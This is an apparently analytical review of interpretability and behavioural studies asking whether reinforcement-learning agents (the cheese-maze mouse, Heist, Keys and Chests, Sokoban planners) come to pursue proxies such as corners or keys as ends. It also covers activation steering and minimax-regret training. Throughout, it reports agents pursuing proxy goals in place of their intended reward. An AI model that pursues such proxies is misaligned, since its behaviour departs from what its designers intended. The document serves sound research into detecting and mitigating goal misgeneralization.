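This result is clearer than the one from Keys and Chests because it is quantified and because the agent didn't have to count anything. No door blocked the agent, so the keys had no use. It still went for the keys instead of the reward, which was just as close, even though keys had only ever been a means of reaching the reward.

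But every key in training had also come with a matching lock, so when a level contained a blue key, fetching it first was always right. The agent may have learned to go to the blue key if there is one, then the green, then the red and then the gem, a rule that works in training without taking locks into account.

### Inside the Heist agent

The student also examined how the network chose its target. The layers that process the picture consist of channels, each a grid of numbers, or activations, laid over the image. The student played through one path in a T-shaped maze four times, with a different object at the end each time, and recorded the activations at every step. A channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for all four objects, but at different levels, so one curve ran above another along its whole length. The correlation between these curves averaged 0.956 in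 one layer and 0.931 in a later one.

The network that Mini and colleagues studied in the simpler maze game had channels specific to the cheese. The Heist network seems to use the same channels for every object and to vary how strongly they activate. If this strength determines the target, adding one constant to all the activations in a layer should redirect the agent, and the student found that it did. The table gives some of the results from the cross-shaped maze.

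| Layer changed | Constant added | What the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Late picture-processing layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Late picture-processing layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Early picture-processing layer | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Early picture-processing layer | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

Changing the first layer worked best for the gem and sent the agent there up to 50% of the time. The agent could usually still find its way around, but it more often collected nothing when the constant was large. The student couldn't predict from the size of the constant which object the agent would go for, and had to try a range of values.

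The proposed explanation is "spatial gating". At the start of a level, some channels have strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations early in a level resemble those from later, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This accounts well for the switch to green, but not for why subtracting a constant sends the agent to the red key, and the student is unsure why it does.

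To test the explanation, the student set the activations in chosen regions to zero without altering the maze. The agent avoided those regions and always went to the untouched one. When the student moved the objects to different arms, the agent still avoided the altered regions, whatever was in them. Altering 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

The negative activations seem to mark a region as unfinished, so that the rest of the network processes an unmarked region as one the agent has already visited. This description is simpler than the student's, in which the activations suppress future targets until their turn comes, and it fits the zeroing experiment better. If negative values kept the agent away from a region, erasing them should have attracted it, but it still stayed away.

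Other measurements are less informative than they appear. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a layer's activations. One probe identified the current target object with 99.3% accuracy. But in ordinary levels the target depends entirely on which keys are left, so a probe that detected only whether the blue key was still on the screen would already do well. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network represents a goal as such. Probes for the direction of the next move did best in a later layer, at 67.3%, which suggests that the network identifies the object before it selects a direction.

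The student also checked whether the shared channels were mixtures of several specialized signals. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate such mixtures, learned the same pattern of shared features at different strengths. Most of the successful attempts to redirect the agent through single features needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of what normally occurs, so they may be better evidence of what the weights permit than of what the agent ordinarily does. The student raises a similar concern about adding constants, which could redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses. The zeroing experiment is stronger evidence of how the agent ordinarily works, because zero is within the normal range.

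All this evidence comes from one small network in one game, and most of it comes from a single saved copy of that network. The general pattern of gating also appeared in other copies, but the roles of particular channels gradually changed during training.

### Do these agents want keys?

An agent that wanted keys for their own sake would gather more than it could use, as the Keys and Chests agent did. The Heist agent's behaviour also fits this explanation, perhaps better than it first appears. Reaching the gem ends the level, so an agent that wanted both the keys and the gem would take the keys first.

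A liking for keys does not easily explain the fixed order. An agent that liked keys should go for the nearest one, but the Heist agent did not choose its targets for efficiency. It would be a strange coincidence if it happened to like blue keys best, green ones next and red ones least, since the doors used to make it collect them in exactly that order. The gating results are also hard to explain by a liking for keys. Setting a region to zero deterred the agent from going for whatever was there, and adding a constant moved it on to the next stage. We would expect both effects if the network tracks how far the agent has got through a sequence.

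A learned order of visits therefore describes the Heist agent well, but it can't describe the Keys and Chests agent, because that game had no set order. Every key was useful in both agents' training, so neither had any reason to learn the difference between a key that leads to something and one that doesn't. By contrast, the shield-collecting agents that had experienced play without monsters in training mostly ignored shields once the monsters were gone.

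This explanation seems to me too easy to treat as a complete answer, however.

It explains why training could not have taught these agents to ignore a useless key, but not what training taught them instead. An agent that wanted chests and assumed every key would help it open one would also have collected the surplus keys. It would still be treating keys as means, just as the passenger who hasn't heard about the pool still treats the tram as a means.

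Evidence from other games is also inconclusive. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports little success in redirecting an agent through its representations of instrumental goals in Craftax, a survival game in which one achievement often depends on another. The paper suggests that the agent had something closer to a set of reflexes, each specific to a goal. But it also cites work showing that a different agent, trained without any explicit model of its surroundings, planned many moves ahead by searching from both ends of a route. So we can't tell from the training method alone whether an agent fetches a key by reflex or to reach what it unlocks.

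To show that keys have *become* ends, someone would also have to find an earlier copy of the network that sought keys only for what they opened. The Cape Town student saved 60 copies at equal intervals during training, and testing the early ones in the cross-shaped maze would be a direct way to look for one.

### The missing controls

Adams and Dickinson made the end worthless for their rats while leaving the means unchanged, which neither experiment did. A version of their test for agents could use red keys that open red chests and blue keys that open blue chests. After ordinary training, the agent would train a little further in levels without keys, where the chests were already unlocked and the red ones were empty. The experimenters would then stop training the agent, put the keys back and count how many of each colour it took.

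The blue keys would serve the same purpose as the rats' free food. Any further training changes weights that the whole network shares, so a drop in key collecting for both colours would mean little. A drop for red keys alone would be good evidence that the agent had been taking them for what was in the chests, though not conclusive, because the network might have learned to avoid red things in general. To check for this, the experimenters would need to include some red objects unrelated to chests. If the agent took both colours equally, it might be acting from habit or might want keys for their own sake, and the same is true of the rats with 500 presses.

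Continued training with surplus keys would help resolve that ambiguity, because only a cached value should fall as keys repeatedly fail to lead to reward. But collecting a surplus key reduces the agent's reward very little. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a 50-step detour reduces the present value of the last chest by about 5%. If the agent were slow to give up surplus keys, it might only be because training gave it little incentive to stop. A routine used for comparison, such as a detour around a wall that has been removed, would therefore have to waste as many steps.

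Finally, nobody discouraged the agents from collecting keys they didn't need. Subtracting points would have no effect on an agent that is no longer learning, so the deterrent has to be something it can see and has already learned to avoid. The experimenters could put a surplus key 10, 20 or 40 steps out of the way, or behind a hazard, and record how often the agent goes for it. They would have to do the same with keys it still needs. If the agent goes equally far for both, it is not taking their usefulness into account. If it gives up sooner on the surplus keys, it must be, even if it picks up every key nearby.

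## Inside the networks: what represents a target and what computes a route

Behavioural tests leave several explanations open, so researchers have also changed activations inside networks, as in the Heist experiments, to see where the agent then goes. Mini and colleagues did this with one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained.

Of the networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, they mainly studied the 5×5 network, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. It has 3.5 million weights, no memory, and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in the picture.

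### When the mouse takes the cheese

A maze can show whether the mouse prefers the cheese or the corner only if the path forks, with one branch leading to each. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no such fork or had the cheese inside the 5×5 region. Although the mouse is known for ignoring the cheese, it reached it in about 71% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

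They then tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The longer each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In two examples from Mini and colleagues' first post about the work, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner but would not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from it.

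Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A mouse with fixed preferences for cheese and corners would also choose differently in different mazes, because it would weigh how far away each was. But then the distance between the cheese and the corner should matter little once the walk to the cheese is taken into account, and it mattered most. How strongly the cheese attracts the mouse seems to depend on where the cheese is. This also fits the deflationary reading, because cheese had only ever brought a reward near the corner, and a learned response may weaken as conditions differ more from training.

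The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is more surprising. The mouse has to walk around the walls, so an agent concerned only with reward would count steps. Mini and colleagues take the effect as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse partly by looking close. This result is less secure than the others because in 4 of the 13 networks they compared, straight-line distance made no difference or had the opposite effect, while the other two distances made the mouse less likely to get the cheese in all 13.

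### Why the corner cannot be the whole goal

In the discussion under Mini and colleagues' post, a defender of their view argues that this network must have learned more than "go to the corner". Going to the corner earns every reward if the cheese is always in the corner square, but a mouse that stops there will often miss cheese that can be anywhere in a 5×5 region. The commenter concludes that training must also have produced some response to the cheese, and adds that a tendency such as heading for the corner can survive training even if it would not earn the most reward on its own.

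This does not prove that there are two goals. A single two-stage rule, "go to the top right, then take the cheese once it is near", would also have done well in training. But the mouse often leaves the route to the corner to get cheese that is outside the region where it was always placed during training, so "near" would have to cover much of the maze.

The 5×5 network is a better place to look for a means that has become an end than the network trained with the cheese in a fixed square, because going to the top right was useful to the 5×5 mouse in training but not enough to reach the cheese. If the corner has become an end for this mouse, it still pursues the cheese as well.

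### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with positive activations where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it.

The CoinRun network may not recognize a coin in an unusual place, but the maze network does register cheese in unusual places, at least in these channels, and the mouse sometimes passes it anyway.

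To check what the channels contribute, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into its computation for the first maze. If the channels matter only because they contain the cheese's location, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the copied activations changed the most probable move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect the mouse's moves mainly through the cheese's location, but apparently not only through that.

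Another measure gave a weaker result. Move probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% across all squares in 30 mazes when the cheese's location in the second maze was random, and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. One of the researchers had expected a clearer difference, but large changes at a few important squares can have little effect on an average over all squares.

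### Moving the target

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5, without retraining the network or changing the other 32,767 activations at that layer. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

They measured the effect across whole mazes with what they call the normalized path probability. If the shortest path to a square takes n moves, and the network gives these moves the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the measure is

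(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is a kind of average probability per move, so it doesn't automatically fall as paths get longer. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, changing one activation in channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and changing one activation in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695.

These figures are average probabilities for single moves, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still get there after a wrong turn. The probabilities also differ greatly between squares, which the average doesn't show.

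The mouse was harder to redirect to targets further from its usual route, which runs from the bottom left to the top right, but the edits still made it more likely to reach them. In a reply under the post, one of the researchers (Mini et al.) guessed that edits to about 11 activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right, but had not measured this. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

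### Adding and subtracting

Another set of experiments changed all the activations at this layer at once. Mini and colleagues recorded them with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector. As the mouse moved, they added a multiple of this vector at every step:

new activations = usual activations + α × (activations with cheese − activations without cheese)

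In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector (α = −1) made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, and it mostly headed for the top right instead. At the starting square, the subtraction gives the activations for a maze without cheese, but it may not do so at other squares. Random changes of a similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect does not come from disturbing the network in just any way.

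Adding the vector, with α = +1, did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. This would be odd if the vector measured how much the network was drawn to cheese. One of the researchers suggested that subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it only marks cheese that the network has already registered. Two other findings support this. Subtracting the vector often made the mouse behave just as it did in the same maze with no cheese, with exceptions in a few mazes. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

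Mini and colleagues made a top-right vector by altering a maze so that the mouse could reach a square higher up in the corner, then taking the difference in activations between the altered and original mazes. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. The vector may instead encode that there is an open path to the corner, since that is what they changed to create it. When they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects.

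### Does the channel show where the cheese is, or draw the mouse to it?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected that the channel might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change that belief but need not change how much the agent wants the cheese.

One of the researchers replied that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, so each does more than record a location. Another replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese. On this view, every motivation eventually breaks down into operations that don't look like motivations, so it isn't surprising that one of them just marks a location.

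The reader accepted this but expected the difference to matter in more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs will not reliably change its behaviour as intended, whereas changing its values might. The researcher who gave the second reply agreed, and said that reliable control of such agents was not the main aim of the work.

The evidence favours the reader's description of the channels themselves. When the researchers marked a false location far from the usual route, the mouse often ignored it, just as it often ignores real cheese there. If the channels themselves attracted the mouse, a strong activation anywhere should have drawn it. The limited reach of the early layers also supports the reader's description. Cheese in the top-left corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel at this layer, so the network has not yet combined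 information about cheese in one corner with information about a mouse in the opposite one. Any decision about whether to cross the maze must come in a later layer.

Even so, this network may have no motivation separate from its representation of where the cheese is. A belief about the cheese's location could guide someone who wants to avoid it as well as someone who wants to eat it, but the mouse only ever had a reason to approach it. Researchers could train another mouse for which cheese brings a reward in green mazes and a penalty in red ones, though nobody appears to have done this. If the same channels marked the cheese in both kinds of maze, and something else determined whether the mouse approached, then that mouse would have separate mechanisms for locating cheese and for deciding whether to approach it.

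Another reader proposed subtracting the cheese vector at later and later layers, on the idea that this should work while the network is still interpreting the picture and stop working where it begins to plan its moves.

### Direction signals near the output

For a training-course project, another researcher studied the last convolutional layer of the same network. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 had much higher activations when the path led up, and channel 73 had much higher activations when it led right.

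In mazes with the cheese in the usual 5×5 region, a total above 30 in channel 121 meant that the way to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the total was often above 30 because the way to the corner led up. The mouse still went up about 95% of the time in these mazes, but usually did not find the cheese. At forks where the total for channel 73 was above 30 and the cheese was outside the usual region, the mouse went right in 98% of cases. The way to the cheese led right in only 33%, and the way to the corner led right in the other 67%.

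To check that channel 121 affected the mouse's moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The gain shows that the channel had been pushing the mouse up when it needed to go elsewhere.

Together with the 11 cheese-tracking channels, this suggests that the network represents the cheese about halfway through, and that its later layers turn this and other information into pushes in particular directions. If the pushes towards the corner are stronger, the mouse goes to the corner. A push "up" is the same signal whether the cheese or the corner lies in that direction. To find a desire for the corner, one would have to examine what makes the channel respond to the path there, which the researcher did not find out.

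The researcher offered what they called a wild guess that the mouse may have learned early in training to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese without entirely losing the first tendency. This would be the reverse of a means becoming an end, because the mouse would have gone to the corner before it pursued cheese.

### A network that plans its pushes

The maze network shows clear signs of pursuing a proxy, but experiments on it have not found a plan, meaning a sequence of future moves that the network computes and then follows. Researchers have found plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

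These networks learned from reward, without a built-in model of the game. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the agent loses 0.1 for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again and gains 10 for finishing the level. The main network is recurrent and applies its three layers three times before every move. It performs better if the experimenters make it wait for a few steps at the start, which suggests that it uses the extra computation to plan. Rules of thumb might produce the same benefit, so researchers looked inside the network.

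In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either was going to happen. Each probe received only the 32 activations in one layer at that square. It did far better than a probe that received the corresponding part of the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

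When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first steps of a level, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first, and then a longer one that would work replaced it. When the agent had to wait, the predictions also improved over the extra rounds of computation. In copies of the network saved during training, the ability to solve more levels after waiting appeared along with the predictions.

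To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At one square at the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that follows that route. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for these edits and for edits that used random patterns of similar size.

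| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on standard difficult levels, where they could read a box's future moves from the network about 50 steps ahead with 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's actions 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. In most cases, the network returned to a better plan once they stopped editing.

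When the edit ended, the agent usually made a new plan for the same puzzle rather than just continuing in the direction it had been given. This is closer to pursuing an end by adjustable means than anything in the maze experiments.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains much of how the plans arise. The network has 96 channels in its three layers, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means the agent will push a box right from that square. Eight other channels mainly mark where the targets are, though some also mark boxes or the agent.

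The network builds a route in stages. Weights that respond to the picture first start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend these segments one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase it. If a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

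They also tested whether the path channels were needed for long plans. At each step, they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

One finding shows the risk of inferring desires from behaviour. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, as it should when each step reduces its reward by 0.1. An observer might conclude that it dislikes long routes, but the activations in these channels don't encode a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the segments from the box and the target meet sooner along it.

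Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned in training to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the activations in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is. In their earlier study, they had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value, because they could not find a value for each plan. The competition between routes partly provides the missing evaluation, but it is an unusual kind, since the outcome depends largely on which segments meet first. Whether it counts as optimization depends on how strictly one uses the word. The case that the network has learned a procedure for building routes to targets is much stronger and doesn't depend on how optimization is defined.

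### Separate places for means and ends

The Sokoban network represents a target and the steps towards it in different places. The signals that mark a target start a route, and the path channels hold the steps. A step is in the plan because it leads to the target, so experimenters can change either the target or the route and see what happens to the other. If they block the route, the network should build another to the same target, and if they remove the target, the steps that led to it should disappear from the plan.

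Suppose a network of this kind learned to play the game with keys and chests. If it used keys only as means, it would build its routes backwards from the chests, through the keys. With the chests removed, it should no longer build routes to the keys. If it still built routes backwards from a key when there were no chests, the key would be serving as a target in its own right.

This would be better evidence than the agent picking up a useless key, because it would show that the agent was planning a route to the key and not just drifting towards it. But it would not show that the key had once been a means. If keys were useful in every training level, the network could have learned from the beginning to start routes at keys, which takes less computation than tracing them back from the chests. That shortcut would act like a cached value, which a network cannot correct once its weights are frozen.

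Changing an agent's target is also difficult in practice. Taufeeque and colleagues had a probe for the agent's next target, but editing the activations to change that target worked only 13.2% of the time at best. The agent still sees the real targets in the picture at every step, which may counteract the edit. So researchers can alter the steps of a plan much more reliably than its target.

The Sokoban experiments also contain no proxy. The agent's targets were always the places where boxes earned a reward, so the experiments could not show whether it would keep pursuing something that had merely led to reward once the reward was gone. The maze network has a proxy, but nobody has shown that it represents the target separately from the route in this way. It might still do so despite having no memory, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward network that plays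 Sokoban. The most direct test of whether means have become ends would need a network that pursues a proxy and also plans.

### What changing a target cannot reveal

The edits to the maze network show that particular activations affect where the mouse goes, and that the network can use the same maze-solving skill to reach different destinations. The behavioural tests could not establish this much. It is therefore reasonable to call a location the mouse's target, in the sense that changing the activations that represent it changes where the mouse goes.

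But something pursued only as a means is a target in this sense too. Suppose the passenger who takes the tram to the pool is told that the tram stop has moved to the next street, and believes it. He will walk to the next street whether he wants to swim or loves riding trams. His change of direction shows that he was heading for the stop and used his belief about where it was, but not why he wanted to get there. Likewise, redirecting the agent by changing an activation in channel 55 shows what it was heading for and that it used that activation to locate it, but not why it was heading there.

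To learn why the mouse goes to the corner, experimenters would have to remove the possible reason and leave the corner unchanged. Subtracting the cheese vector comes close, since it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the mouse then mostly heads for the top right. The corner therefore seems to attract the mouse independently of the cheese, although training never included a maze without cheese, and an agent that wanted cheese but could not see any might well go where the cheese had always been.

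This explanation works less well for mazes where the cheese is in plain view away from the corner. The network represents the cheese's location, yet the mouse sometimes goes to the corner anyway. An agent using that information to get cheese would have no reason to go there. This counts against the idea that the corner is still a means to the cheese, but a mouse that simply responds to the maze's layout would behave the same way.

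## How training history changes what is pursued

A proxy that an agent pursues may have started as a means and become an end, or it may have been an end all along. Researchers can tell which only from the agent's training history, but most studies of proxy pursuit examine one network after training, when any such change is already over. To detect the change, researchers have to compare agents with different training histories, or copies of one agent saved at different points in training.

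### One goal after another

Brown and Young made the first kind of comparison. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. There were 12 possible goals, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring). They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps with PPO. Then they made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

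Next they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added green objects and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent ran through 100 mazes per pair.

Training had not prepared the agents to choose between objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. These scores only work if an agent's choices are consistent. For example, an agent that prefers A to B by odds of 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1 should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the favourite in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure is an average over 298 agents, including 190 that they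 trained with an extra, unrewarded object in some of the mazes.

The scores also show that a goal's shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than its colour, and that crosses had the most influence. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

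### What the earlier goal leaves behind

The first stage of training still affected what agents pursued after the second, so they were not simply pursuing whatever had last brought a reward. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross lacked. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared each one with agents whose first goal had lacked the feature in question.

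When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also interfered with the later training. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably, but it made little difference when the goals had no features in common.

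Brown and Young compare this to blocking in animal conditioning, where an animal that has already learned that one signal predicts food learns little about a second signal presented with the first. They also mention a more mundane explanation, that neural networks often become less able to learn new things as training goes on.

### Predicting preferences from history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its list of training goals, without looking at the agent itself. Each object has a value v, and in a maze with objects a and b the probability that the agent reaches a first is

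P(a) = exp(vₐ) / (exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The list w contains ten adjustable numbers that summarize what the agent has come to value. S is a fixed table that determines how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one spills over to others.

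The model simulates training by adjusting w so that the agent becomes more likely to reach its goal. A further term, with a strength of τ, stops it from becoming perfectly reliable. The adjustments end when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and the result is approximately

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Geometrically, the settings of w that give a goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface, and training on that goal moves w to the nearest point on it. Training on another goal then moves w from there to the nearest point on that goal's surface. The final w gives the latest goal a value of 1/τ, but its exact position depends on where w started.

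A simplified example shows how this produces the effects that Brown and Young observed. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, nothing spills over, all values start at 0, and 1/τ is 1.4, close to the value they fitted. The table shows each feature's value after training.

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
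| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.70 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds the other 0.70, split equally between red and cross. The cross therefore ends up with half the value it has in the first row, while the diamond keeps all of its value because training on red crosses doesn't change it. The old goal, the red diamond, is now worth 1.75 and the current goal, the red cross, is worth 1.40, so this imaginary agent would slightly prefer the object that is no longer rewarded.

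The model, fitted to all 298 agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the latest goal was right in 77.3%, so an agent's history evidently matters. But a version that used both goals and ignored their order was right in 87.1%. The order of training has a real effect but accounts for little of the variation. This makes it hard to interpret the data as means becoming ends, because that interpretation depends on which goal came first.

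The evidence comes from one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the difference between any two agents, though averages over many agents are more reliable. The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values is only approximately right, since giving each agent a separate value for every object fits its choices better than giving it one for every feature.

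### Persistence without correction

These agents kept pursuing blue diamonds after 3 million steps in which blue diamonds earned no reward. Continuing to pursue something after it stops being rewarded is one sign that it has become an end.

However, the mazes in the 108 agents' second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agents had no chance to learn that reaching one no longer earned a reward. An agent with a cached value for keys is in the same position if it switches to the door and never updates its estimate again. A harder test would leave the old goal in the mazes during the second stage, where going to it would waste steps. Brown and Young's model also covers mazes with an unrewarded object. In that version, training lowers the value of the object's features as long as the agent still goes to it too often. If the model is right, the old preference would weaken once it made the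 agent waste steps. In that respect it would resemble a cached value rather than a miser's love of money.

The targets that persisted were also never means. The first stage rewarded reaching the blue diamond, and reaching it led to nothing further. These agents are more like someone who still likes the food of his childhood than like Mill's miser.

The form of the preferences also fits the deflationary reading. An agent trained on a blue diamond responds to blueness and to diamond shapes in objects it has never seen, roughly in proportion to how much of each is present, rather than to blue diamonds as such. Because these responses add up, the agent's choices will fit a single scale whether or not it wants anything, so the 89.73% figure is weaker evidence of desire than it sounds. But people's desires also extend to similar things, so this additive pattern isn't evidence against desire either.

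I would put more weight on the blocking effect, which suggests why training might not turn means into ends. In the model, learning stops once the agent reaches its goal reliably enough. An agent that already fetched keys to open chests would be getting its reward, so there would be no missing reward to make training give keys a value of their own. This extrapolates the effect from objects that share a colour to a means and its end, and nobody has tested whether it holds there. Training might also give keys their own value for another reason, for instance if a direct response to keys is simpler for the network to compute.

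### Choosing levels that expose the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies the training history in another way, by changing which levels the agent trains on. It uses three games. In the first, cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests.

The study begins with a proof that ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 per level, and that pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the rewarded goal in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.001, the average loss is at most 0.001, and training that stops slightly below the best possible average may never remove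 the proxy.

The proposed remedy is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it earns much less than it could have. If the mouse goes to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, so the method picks more levels like that one. One version keeps a store of 4,096 levels and replaces those with low regret. Another, ACCEL, also makes slightly altered copies of stored levels. The study proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will lose at most ε on any mixture of levels, including mixtures where proxy and goal differ on every level.

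With levels drawn at random, the corner-seeking and key-gathering behaviour persisted until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing ones, compared with the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods did well when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible score, which worked in every game at every rate tested above zero, the lowest being 1 level in 100,000. Exact scores are usually unavailable, so the experimenters also tried estimating the best possible score from the highest one the agent had ever achieved on that level. In Keys and Chests, this version of ACCEL did worse than drawing levels at random, apparently because the agent seldom opened all the chests, so its highest score was a poor estimate of the best possible one.

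To rule out incompetence, the experimenters also scored their agents on the proxies, giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. The agents that earned little real reward earned many of these points. For Keys and Chests, they found a proxy score hard to define, so they used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. This check is cruder because it doesn't distinguish gathering keys for their own sake from gathering them too early.

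### Was it ever an end?

In most of these experiments, the agents trained on high-regret levels from the beginning were different agents from the ones that pursued the corner. A child who grows up without money and never becomes a miser can teach us something about what causes miserliness, but not how firmly misers are attached to their money. Similarly, these experiments help explain what causes agents to pursue a proxy, but they don't show that the corner was only weakly an end for the agents that pursued it.

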